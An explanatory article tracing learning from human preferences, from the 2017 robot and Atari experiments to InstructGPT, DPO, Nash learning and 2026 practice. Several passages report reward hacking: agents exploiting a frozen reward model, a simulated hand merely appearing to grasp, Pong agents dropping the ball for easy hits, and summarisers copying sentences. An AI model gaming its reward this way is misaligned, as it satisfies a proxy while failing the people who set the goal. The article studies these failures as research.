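Training minimizes the sum of $-\ln\hat P$ over the recorded answers. When a clip wins, training pushes up the reward of every step in it by the same amount, because the formula uses only the clip's total reward. The network can learn which steps mattered only from many clips, as similar steps appear repeatedly in the winning ones.

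Christiano and colleagues also assumed that the rater answers at random 10 per cent of the time. This changes the prediction to $0.9\hat P+0.05$, so the model never gives either clip more than a 95 per cent chance of being preferred. If the rater chooses the wrong clip when the totals differ by 8, the plain formula produces a gradient of nearly 1 towards narrowing the difference, the most that any answer can produce. With the allowance for random answers, the gradient is only 0.006, so the mistake barely changes the totals.

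All the clips in a task have the same length, so adding a constant to the reward for every step does not change any prediction. In the cleaning-robot example, such a constant made a detour look better than the direct route. Christiano and colleagues set the average reward to zero. They also removed the rules that end an episode when a robot falls over or a player dies, because these rules could reveal the task to the agent. Removing them also made the constant harmless, since the agent could no longer gain reward by making an episode longer or shorter.

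Adding up the rewards in a clip makes sense only if raters judge clips by their total reward. The instructions in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* told contractors to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to consider only events they had seen. Under that rule, raters should not mark down a clip of a car speeding towards a wall if it ends before the crash. The instructions therefore favoured judgements based on total reward over those based on regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later showed that instructions can influence raters in this way.

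### Asking where the networks disagree

In most experiments the reward model was an ensemble of three networks, and the system normalized and averaged their scores. Each network trained on a different random sample of the answers, so the networks' scores could differ on clips for which there was little evidence.

The system generated ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and showed the rater those on which the networks' predictions varied most. As with information gain, a pair on which the networks disagree scores higher than one for which they all predict a 50 per cent chance of the rater preferring either option.

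Christiano and colleagues cited *Active Reward Learning* (Daniel, Viering and colleagues, 2014), in which a robot learned to grasp objects, for this use of uncertainty. That system fitted a Gaussian process to numerical ratings and requested another only if the model's uncertainty was large compared with the rater's noise. The ensemble has no formula for uncertainty, and Christiano and colleagues called their method "a crude approximation". They would have preferred to choose questions by the expected value of the answer, and cited APRIL as an example of this approach.

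### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

The first experiments covered eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a four-legged robot run. Human raters answered 700 questions per task. For comparison, a program answered 350, 700 or 1,400 questions using the true reward, and other agents trained directly on the true reward.

With 700 answers, the agents nearly matched those trained on the true reward. With 1,400 simulated answers they did slightly better, perhaps because the learned reward also credited behaviour that usually leads to success. Human answers ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, except on the four-legged robot, where they worked better. The instructions asked the raters to prefer an upright robot, and this preference helped it learn.

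Christiano and colleagues noted that the true reward in each of these tasks was a quadratic function of the network's inputs, so a simpler model could have learned it. They ran each human experiment only once, so small differences between the results with human and simulated raters may be due to chance.

The seven Atari games were harder. The network's input was four consecutive frames of 84 × 84 pixels, with the score blacked out, and human raters answered 5,500 questions per game. On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 simulated answers were enough to match or come close to the performance of training on the true reward. On Space Invaders and Breakout, training on simulated answers never matched that performance, although the agents improved considerably.

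Agents trained on human answers often did about as well as agents trained on 40 per cent fewer simulated answers. Christiano and colleagues suggested that this was because raters made mistakes, contractors disagreed with one another, and uneven working hours concentrated the answers on certain stages of training. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, counted both Q\*bert and Breakout as failures. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human answers did better than the one trained on the true reward. An agent exploring at random seldom overtakes another car, so it seldom scores, but the raters also rewarded progress towards overtaking.

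The raters took 3 to 5 seconds per question and between half an hour and five hours per task. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari game cost about \$36 in labour and \$25 in computing, so asking even fewer questions would have saved little money. They state in the conference abstract that people gave feedback on about 0.1 per cent of the agent's experience, but another version gives less than 1 per cent. Only the second figure is correct for the Atari games, where 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips contain 275,000 steps, about 0.55 per cent of the 50 million in training.

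The method could also teach behaviour for which no reward existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 answers, which took a person less than an hour to give. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) adds that the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, and that a reward function that took two hours to write by hand produced a less elegant flip. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 answers, and an Enduro agent learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300. The researchers answered these questions themselves and judged the results by watching videos. In a less successful test, a simulated hand learned only to look as if it was grasping an object.

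### Removing parts of the method

Christiano and colleagues next used simulated answers to test the method with one part removed or changed at a time. Choosing questions by disagreement was not clearly better than choosing them at random, and on some tasks it made the agent worse. Wilson and colleagues, by contrast, had needed hundreds fewer questions on the mountain car when they chose them carefully. They had drawn their policies from a posterior over at most 100 parameters, which measures the learner's uncertainty much better than three neural networks do.

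Clips were more useful than single frames, which would have required many more comparisons for the same result. Raters needed some time to understand even a very short clip, so Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest length at which judging time rose in proportion to length.

The researchers also tried giving the model each clip's true total reward instead of a comparison. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because reward sizes varied so widely that the totals were hard to predict. Neither kind of feedback was consistently better on the Atari games, where the researchers had reduced every reward to its sign.

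One test collected all the human comparisons of clips at the start of training. The clips came from an agent that could hardly play, so the reward model learned only part of the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept the ball going back and forth endlessly. Leike and colleagues explained that as the agent explores, the reward model has to estimate rewards for situations on which it has had no feedback, and it can overestimate them. If raters keep giving feedback during training, they see the strange behaviour and can rate it lower.

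### Which earlier work it followed

Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as two papers by Akrour and colleagues, APRIL and the 2014 paper on programming by feedback. In all three, the learner shows behaviour to a person, fits a utility function to the person's preferences, improves its policy and asks again. The earlier papers used a linear utility function and had people compare whole trajectories. The 2017 experiments needed about a hundred times as many comparisons, but less than ten times as much human time, because people compared short clips.

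Christiano and colleagues took the method of showing raters pairs of short segments from Wilson and colleagues. Wilson and colleagues could start both segments from the same state, but the 2017 system could not, so a segment may look better only because the agent was already in a good position. Christiano and colleagues also cited Fürnkranz and colleagues' 2012 paper, but only as earlier work on learning from preferences.

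They did not cite Chu and Ghahramani. There are three indirect links, all through papers they did cite:

- Wilson and colleagues took their probit response model from the 2005 paper.
- Brochu, Brochu and de Freitas (2010), in *A Bayesian Interactive Optimization Approach to Procedural Animation Design*, used Chu and Ghahramani's model to help animators find good settings for simulated smoke.
- APRIL discussed Brochu and colleagues' 2007 program, which used the same model, and objected that such Bayesian methods "hardly scale up to large-dimensional continuous spaces".

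None of these links shows that the Gaussian-process model shaped the 2017 method. Christiano and colleagues kept the short segments used by Wilson and colleagues but replaced the probit response model, the part that came from Chu and Ghahramani. They credited their formula to Bradley and Terry and to work on choice by the psychologists Luce and Shepard.

The mathematics is nevertheless very similar. Chu and Ghahramani minimized the sum of $-\ln\Phi(z_k)$ plus a penalty on utilities that the kernel made improbable. The 2017 method minimizes the same kind of sum, with a logistic curve in place of $\Phi$ and a penalty on large network weights in place of the kernel-based penalty. The two are similar because both derive from the statistics of paired comparisons, so the similarity does not imply that either method influenced the other.

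### What the change gained and lost

Four frames of 84 × 84 pixels contain 28,224 numbers. A squared-exponential kernel can compare two such inputs, but it measures their similarity by the total difference between their pixels. In Pong, a screen with the ball just in front of the paddle differs by only a few pixels from one with the ball just past it. A Gaussian process with this kernel would therefore predict almost the same reward for both, although one shows a save and the other a lost point. A neural network can learn to predict different rewards based on those few pixels.

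The amount of data is also a problem for a Gaussian process. To predict the reward for one step, it would have to compare that step with all 275,000 steps in the rated clips, and repeat this throughout 50 million steps of training. Approximations can reduce the computation, but they do not provide a kernel that measures meaningful similarity between screen images.

The tradeoff was that the learner no longer had a posterior. Far from its data, a Gaussian process returns to its prior, so in the earlier examples the estimate goes back to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. A neural network has no such default. The networks for the robot tasks were piecewise linear, so their scores change at a constant rate far enough from the data.

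For example, suppose raters have seen a robot run at speeds of up to 3 metres per second and have always preferred the faster run. A network that gives 3 metres per second a score of 3 may give 10 metres per second a score of 10, although nobody has judged a run that fast. A Gaussian process with a length scale of 1 metre per second would give the same run a score close to 0, with very high uncertainty. Training an agent to maximize the network's score can therefore push it towards behaviour that nobody has judged.

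The return to the prior protects the learner only partly, because an unfamiliar behaviour with a score of 0 still beats a familiar one with a negative score. But the learner would at least see from the standard deviation that the score was uncertain. Three networks with the same design and overlapping data may all make the same mistake, in which case their scores agree and the learner sees no sign of a problem. The 2017 method relied on new answers from the rater to correct such mistakes.

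### Adding demonstrations

Preferences alone helped the agent little in games where it had to explore for a long time before anything good happened, because the rater had only aimless behaviour to compare. Comparisons also provide only a few hundred bits of information per hour. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues therefore first trained the agent to imitate recordings of an expert player, then improved it with a reward learned from comparisons (*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, 2018).

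They also replaced the 2017 learning algorithm, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, with a deep version of Q-learning. The table gives average scores with simulated answers. The last two columns show the algorithm's scores with demonstrations and the true reward, and the expert's scores. The runs with demonstrations and a learned reward also used extra comparisons, which the system generated by ranking the expert's clips above the agent's early ones.

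| Game | Preferences only, 2017 algorithm | Preferences only, Q-learning | Preferences and demonstrations | True reward and demonstrations | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 10,000 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 | 16,204 |
| Breakout | 20 | 100 | 85 | 310 | 38 |
| Enduro | 0 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 | 641 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 | 19 | 11 | −8 |
| Q\*bert | 13,000 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 | 89,210 |
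| Seaquest | 1,200 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 | 74,374 |
| Hero | – | – | 35,000 | 106,000 | 71,023 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | – | – | 3,000 | 4,640 | 33,220 |
| Private Eye | – | – | 52,000 | 42,500 | 72,415 |

The 2017 algorithm used 5,500 answers and the others used 6,800. Even so, the differences between the first two columns are large and neither column is consistently higher, so a low score does not by itself mean that the reward model was bad.

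Without demonstrations, the agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. In most of the games that did not depend on exploration, demonstrations made little difference, and in Enduro they hurt performance because the expert had played poorly. Ibarz and colleagues described the results on Pong and Enduro as superhuman, but the expert lost at Pong by an average of eight points.

Seaquest shows a limitation of learning only which clip is better. The player earns a large reward for bringing divers to the surface and smaller ones for shooting enemies. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a rater gives the same answer whether two clips earn rewards of 10 and 11 or 10 and 100. Their simulated rater made no errors in these runs, so its error rate gave no information about the size of the difference either. The agent never learned to surface, partly because the researchers had removed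 the ends of episodes, which left only a small penalty for running out of air.

When contractors replaced the program, results were similar in most games, better in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors gave wrong answers 5 to 10 per cent of the time, but this mattered much only in Montezuma's Revenge. More often, their attempts to be helpful caused the problems. In Pong and Breakout they favoured clips in which the agent hit the ball, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they punished deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. They also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, which trapped it in repetitive behaviour that Ibarz and colleagues called "reward pits".

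They chose clips at random. They had tried selecting them by ensemble disagreement, but this brought no improvement and slowed the reward model's training.

### Training on a frozen reward

To test the learned rewards, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from the best run on each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside a changing model, although a finished model should have made learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. As training went on, the predicted reward rose steeply while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the model wrongly scored as excellent.

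This is stronger evidence of the problem than the 2017 test with early answers, in which the model was trained only on bad play. This model was trained on 6,800 answers collected throughout a successful run, and a new agent still found its errors. While answers kept coming, Ibarz and colleagues saw only temporary drops in the score. They concluded that continuing feedback effectively prevented this kind of exploitation in Atari games, where a bad score was easy to recognize.

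### Robots in 2025 and 2026

Later work on robots has mainly tried to reduce the number of questions people must answer. *PEBBLE* (2021) lets the agent explore before any questions are asked, so the first clips are more varied. It also recalculates the rewards for all the agent's past experience each time the reward model changes, instead of discarding that experience.

Some recent methods infer preferences from corrections. When a person takes over from a robot, the learner treats the person's action as better than the robot's. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that this raised the average success rate by 24.5 per cent on five tasks with real robots. *OHP-RL* (2026) applied a similar idea to three tasks with a real robot arm.

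*CoRe* (2026) replaces the human rater with a vision-language model, a network that interprets both images and text. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) uses such a network to reduce the number of answers needed. *Robometer* (2026) uses comparisons of trajectories to train reward models meant to work across many robot tasks. It cites Bıyık and colleagues' Gaussian-process reward from 2020, so robotics researchers still know that line of work.

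Researchers have also sought more detailed feedback than a choice between two options. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) cites earlier studies in which people answered questions about particular features as well as making comparisons, or gave feedback in ordinary language.

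## 2019 to 2026: reward models for language models

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to imitate a huge collection of writing, both good and bad. In 2019, a group at OpenAI that included three of the 2017 paper's six authors applied that paper's method to a language model with 774 million parameters.

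Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues said in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) that they were following Christiano and colleagues (2017). They cited none of the earlier papers by Chu and Ghahramani, Fürnkranz, Akrour or Wilson, so any influence from that work probably came through the paper by Christiano and colleagues.

### Choosing the best of four

The raters read the start of a text and picked the best of four continuations. Because reading the start takes time, offering four continuations used the raters' time better than offering two. In an earlier version, raters scored continuations from 1 to 10, but good raters used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the model's writing changed.

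The reward model was a copy of the language model with a new final layer that output a single number, $r_i$, for each option $i$. It gave option $b$ a probability of $e^{r_b}/\sum_i e^{r_i}$ of being chosen, which is the Bradley–Terry formula when there are only two options.

Two of the tasks were about style. Raters preferred the model trained with 5,000 answers to the original 88 per cent of the time when the aim was cheerful text, and 86 per cent of the time when it was vivid description. Using 20,000 answers brought no clear improvement.

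Summarisation needed more data, and the results were harder to interpret. After training on 60,000 answers from raters, the model produced summaries that raters preferred to human-written ones for 96 per cent of Reddit posts and 84 per cent of news articles. But it had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Raters preferred a program that copied the first three sentences of the source to the trained model for 55 per cent of the posts and 60 per cent of the articles.

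Ziegler and colleagues told raters to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying. A copied sentence is usually accurate, and a rater can check it quickly. The researchers concluded that the raters had been judging something different from the quality the model was supposed to learn.

### Better raters, better summaries

The 2019 system retrained its reward model on new human judgments while the policy was learning. For summaries, this worked better than using only judgments of the original model's writing, but it left little time to find careless raters before their judgments entered the training data.

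For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons in large batches and retrained the models between batches. They gave raters detailed instructions, answered their questions in a chat room and sent them regular feedback. The resulting dataset contains 64,832 pairwise comparisons of summaries.

Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on these comparisons to the human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human-written summaries, the figure was 43 per cent. Part of the improvement came from longer summaries. After a correction for length, raters still preferred a 6.7-billion-parameter version's summaries to the human-written ones about 65 per cent of the time.

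The table shows how often people agreed in these two studies and in a third from 2022.

| Study | Task | Agreement by chance | Between researchers | Between researchers and raters | Between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, cheerful text | Best of four | 25% | 62% | 44% | 38% |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Best of four | 25% | 61% | 38% | 46% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Better of two | 50% | 73% | 77% | – |
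| Ouyang and colleagues, instructions | Ranking of four to nine | 50% per pair | – | – | 73% |

The main text of the 2019 paper gives 38 and 46 per cent as the rates of agreement between researchers and raters, but the detailed figures in its appendix list them as rates of agreement between pairs of raters.

Agreement on four-way and two-way choices can be compared by measuring how far it rises from chance towards 100 per cent. For Reddit summaries, agreement among the researchers was 48 per cent of the way there in 2019 and 46 per cent in 2020, so the task was about as ambiguous as before. Agreement between researchers and raters rose from 17 per cent to 54 per cent on the same measure. The raters had come much closer to the researchers' idea of a good summary, which made them better teachers for this purpose but doesn't prove that the idea was right.

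### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summaries to almost any request that a user might type. They started from GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, and called the result InstructGPT. Training had three stages:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good responses to some of a set of 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate the demonstrations. This is supervised fine-tuning.
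2. Raters ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
3. The model practised on 31,000 further prompts, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted it to earn more reward.

Ranking four responses produces six comparisons and ranking nine produces 36, so the second stage yielded between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. These were far from independent, since a ranking of nine responses carries at most 18.5 bits of information, about half of what 36 independent comparisons could carry. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They prevented this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt together.

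Raters preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. On tasks such as summarizing a given text, InstructGPT made up information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. InstructGPT was not significantly less biased than GPT-3 on two standard tests of social bias.

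To test whether the reward model had learned more than the habits of particular raters, the researchers divided the raters into five groups and trained the model on four groups at a time. It correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of the choices made by raters in the training groups and 69.6 per cent of the choices made by raters in the group left out.

The raters agreed with one another only 72.6 per cent of the time, which limits how high these figures could be. If raters judge each pair independently, even a perfect predictor of the majority's choice would be only 73 to 84 per cent accurate. Its accuracy would be 84 per cent if all pairs were equally hard, and 73 per cent if some were obvious and the rest were coin tosses.

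Ouyang and colleagues stressed that their method trained the model to match the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, rather than "human values" in general. Raters put helpfulness first when they ranked responses for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the reward model learned a somewhat different trade-off from the one used to judge the results.

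### The reward model's loss

Let $x$ be a prompt, $y_w$ the response that a rater preferred and $y_l$ the one that lost. Training the reward model $r$ means minimizing

$$L(r)=-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\,E\big[\ln\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big],\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, not a noise level, and $K$ is the number of responses the rater ranked. Dividing by $\binom{K}{2}$, the number of pairs, gives each ranking the same weight regardless of length. For a pair of responses with scores 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 if the rater preferred the first and 1.31 if the rater preferred the second.

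As in every Bradley–Terry model, the predicted preferences depend only on the differences between scores. Raters compare only responses to the same prompt, so a different constant could be added to the scores for each prompt without changing the predictions. A score of 3 for a poem and 1 for tax advice therefore doesn't mean that the poem is better. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

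### The objective and its KL penalty

In the third stage, the model being trained is a policy $\pi$, which gives each response $y$ a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$. InstructGPT's training maximizes

$$E\left[r(x,y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,E_{\text{pretrain}}\big[\ln\pi(x)\big].$$

The first average is over prompts and the policy's own responses. Its terms do different jobs:

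- **The reward** $r(x,y)$ favours responses that the reward model scores highly.
- **The KL penalty** charges the policy for departing from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model after supervised fine-tuning. If the policy makes a response four times as likely as before, that response costs $\beta\ln4\approx1.39\beta$. Averaged over the policy's responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point.
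- **The pretraining term**, with weight $\gamma$, rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary text well. Without it, InstructGPT got worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation.

According to Stiennon and colleagues, the KL penalty stops the policy from settling on a single kind of response and keeps its responses similar to those on which the reward model was trained. In the 2019 style tasks, the raters had judged only style, so the penalty was also needed to keep the text coherent. Without it, the policy trained to write cheerfully produced strings such as "flowed instantly easily easily easily".

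A programming error in one of Ziegler and colleagues' training runs reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the error also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the text stayed fluent while training pushed the policy toward whatever raters liked least. Raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low marks, and the model soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

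The penalty still allows large changes. For cheerful text, Ziegler and colleagues set the KL divergence to 10, so a typical continuation was about $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$ times as likely under the new policy as under the old one. These continuations were only about 24 tokens long, so each token became about 1.5 times as likely on average.

### The pipeline beside the early methods

| Part of the method | Gaussian-process and early reinforcement-learning methods | Language-model pipeline |
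|---|---|---|
| Judging which options are similar | A kernel over features that a person chose | Features that the network learned in pretraining |
| What the learner knows about utility | A posterior distribution | One score per response |
| Link function | Usually probit | Logit |
| Collecting answers | Often one question at a time, chosen for its expected value | Large batches of sampled responses |
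| The situation and the decision | State and action, such as tumour size and dose | Prompt and response |
| Far from the data | Estimates return to the prior | The KL penalty discourages unlikely responses |

Pretraining accounts for much of the difference in what the methods can do. Nobody could list the features that make an answer to an arbitrary question helpful, and a network trained from scratch would have to learn English from the raters' choices. A pretrained network already represents the difference between a polite refusal and a rude one, so it only has to learn from the comparisons which one people prefer.

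Reward models for language models could include a posterior, but their designers usually choose to leave it out. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways to measure reward uncertainty, still describes the Bradley–Terry loss as standard and says that most reward models ignore epistemic uncertainty.

InstructGPT generates a response one token at a time, but its reward model scores the whole response, and the episode then ends. The closest early parallel is therefore Chu and Ghahramani's method for ranking options within a context, with the prompt as the context. Comparing two responses to the same prompt also resembles comparing roll-outs from the same state, since neither starts from a better position.

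The KL penalty and the Gaussian process's return to the prior both discourage a policy from choosing unfamiliar options, but they measure unfamiliarity differently. A Gaussian process's uncertainty is higher for options unlike those that raters have judged. The KL penalty depends on how likely a response was before reinforcement learning, whether or not raters have judged anything like it. An unusual response can therefore incur a large penalty even if raters have often praised it, while a common type of response that nobody has judged incurs little or no penalty.

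### Direct preference optimization

The three-stage pipeline is complicated because its final stage repeatedly generates new responses, scores them and adjusts the policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a policy can learn directly from the comparisons. DPO starts from the same objective without the pretraining term.

**The best policy has a formula.** For any reward function $r$, the policy that maximizes the penalized objective is

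$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute $r=\beta\ln(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\ln Z$ into the objective. For a given prompt it becomes $\beta\ln Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. The first part doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when $\pi=\pi^*$.

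Suppose there are only three possible responses to a prompt:

| Response | Starting probability | Reward | Best policy, β = 10 | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.98 |

With a large $\beta$, the policy stays close to the reference model, and with a small $\beta$, it nearly always gives the response with the highest reward. Ziegler and colleagues had used the same formula in 2019 to check how close their training came to the optimum. But nobody can calculate $Z(x)$ exactly for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible response.

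**The formula also works backwards.** Taking logarithms gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x).$$

**The unknown term cancels.** The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and $\beta\ln Z(x)$ is the same for both. In the example with $\beta=1$, $\ln Z$ is 0.77, and the logarithms of the probability ratios are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. They differ from the true rewards by a constant and leave every predicted preference unchanged. Putting them into the reward model's loss gives

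$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)=-E\left[\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The ambiguity that Thurstone had to settle by convention, where to put zero, is thus what makes the method possible.

DPO uses the policy itself as the reward model instead of training a separate one, and scores each response by $\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. At the start of training the policy equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so every response scores 0. Each comparison then raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, and the change is larger when the loser currently has the higher score, as in Chu and Ghahramani's model. DPO also keeps the usual assumptions about the rater, including a single utility and logistic noise.

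Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. When GPT-4 judged summaries of Reddit posts, DPO's beat the human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, and PPO's did so 57 per cent of the time. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58 per cent of the time. These results support DPO as a simpler alternative at that size, but they don't settle how the methods compare on much larger models.

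DPO also has trouble when one option wins every comparison, which is common because most datasets contain only one judgment for each pair of responses. If nothing else limits the fit, DPO can keep reducing its loss by driving the losing response's probability towards zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists a variant called IPO that guards against this. Another variant, KTO, learns from single responses marked as desirable or undesirable instead of from comparisons.

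DPO in its basic form also learns from a fixed set of responses. A developer who wants continuing feedback, as in the 2017 method, has to sample new responses from the trained model, collect new comparisons and train again.

### Learning preferences without a reward

DPO removes the reward model but still assumes that every response has a single utility. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) drops that assumption. Its preference model takes two responses together and estimates $P(y\succ y'\mid x)$, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first, so it can represent cyclic preferences.

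Without utilities there may be no best response, so Munos and colleagues look for the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

Here $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the probability that a person prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. If two players each choose a policy and try to win this comparison, the solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can do better by switching alone. No other policy beats the equilibrium policy $\pi^*$ more than half the time.

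Munos and colleagues illustrate the idea with three responses and three kinds of people. Each kind has a firm preference between two of the responses and chooses at random in the other comparisons. Suppose 32 per cent prefer B to A, 34 per cent prefer A to C, and 34 per cent prefer C to B. Then B beats A 66 per cent of the time, A beats C 67 per cent and C beats B 67 per cent. A has a slightly higher average win rate than the others, so a Bradley–Terry model ranks it first, and a policy that maximizes the reward without a penalty always chooses A. The equilibrium policy chooses A and B 34 per cent of the time each, and C 32 per cent. If the shares of the groups change slightly, the equilibrium policy's probabilities also change slightly, whereas the reward-maximizing policy can switch from always choosing A to always choosing B.

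They argue that the equilibrium better reflects the diversity of people's preferences, which is true when preferences form a cycle but not in general. In the earlier example of pooled raters, 60 per cent ranked the options A, B, C and 40 per cent ranked them B, C, A. A Bradley–Terry model put B first, but the equilibrium policy always chooses A, because A beats both of the others 60 per cent of the time. The 40 per cent who like A least have no effect on the result. The equilibrium's advantage here is that the questionnaire's designer can't change the winner by comparing some pairs more often than others, provided there are enough data to estimate every probability accurately.

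The 2011 and 2012 work on preference-based policy iteration also learned preferences between options instead of utilities. Munos and colleagues cite the 2011 paper as earlier work on ranking actions, but base their own method on game theory. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues with first considering this form of learning.

The two approaches differ most in how they turn preferences into a decision. The 2012 algorithm adds up each action's votes against all the others. In the pooled-rater example, A would get 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 votes and B would get 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, so the algorithm would choose B, as Bradley–Terry does. Learning preferences directly therefore doesn't by itself avoid the effects of averaging. The newer method doesn't need the 2012 algorithm's separate classifiers, because a single neural network can read any two responses.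 But the 2012 framework allowed options to be incomparable, while the newer model always gives probabilities that add up to 1.

In practice, the current policy writes one response and an opponent writes another. The reward is the preference model's estimate of the probability that the first response is preferred. A KL penalty again keeps the policy near its starting point. The best opponents in the experiments were mixtures of the current policy and the original model.

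One such policy beat a conventional RLHF model 60 per cent of the time at summarising Reddit posts, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. A policy trained only against the original model lost to the RLHF model 85 per cent of the time. Munos and colleagues did not claim that their method was better than RLHF. The two methods relied on different learned models, whose quality could explain the difference in results, and the researchers had not tuned each method's settings.

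### How developers use comparisons now

By 2026, human comparisons were one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) discusses RLHF alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and reinforcement learning with rubrics. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution. A rubric is a written list of criteria, and a language model judges how well a response meets each one. AI feedback, in which a language model makes the comparisons, also remains in use because it is cheaper than paying people.

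Developers' own documents confirm that people still compare responses, but they give few details:

- **Anthropic.** In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says that it engages crowd workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". It describes the aim of the training after pretraining as behaviour that matches the values in Claude's constitution, a document written by the company. On its page about Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic adds that the training data may include feedback from users.
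- **OpenAI.** The system card for GPT-5.6 lists material from users, human trainers and researchers among the training data, and OpenAI says there that its models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports alignment improvements that range from the choice of pretraining data to the grading of responses during reinforcement learning.
- **DeepSeek.** The Chinese developer also uses comparisons to evaluate finished systems. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) counts wins, losses and ties between two ways of searching for information. On 196 easy factual questions, the version that searched in several steps won 110 times, lost 43 times and tied 43 times.

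"Preference selection" shows that Anthropic collects comparisons, but not whether it uses them to train a separate reward model, to train the policy directly or for something else. The evidence that the Bradley–Terry reward model is still standard comes from research papers. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) calls RLHF the dominant way to align language models with what users want, and describes the same combination of a learned reward and a KL penalty that InstructGPT used.

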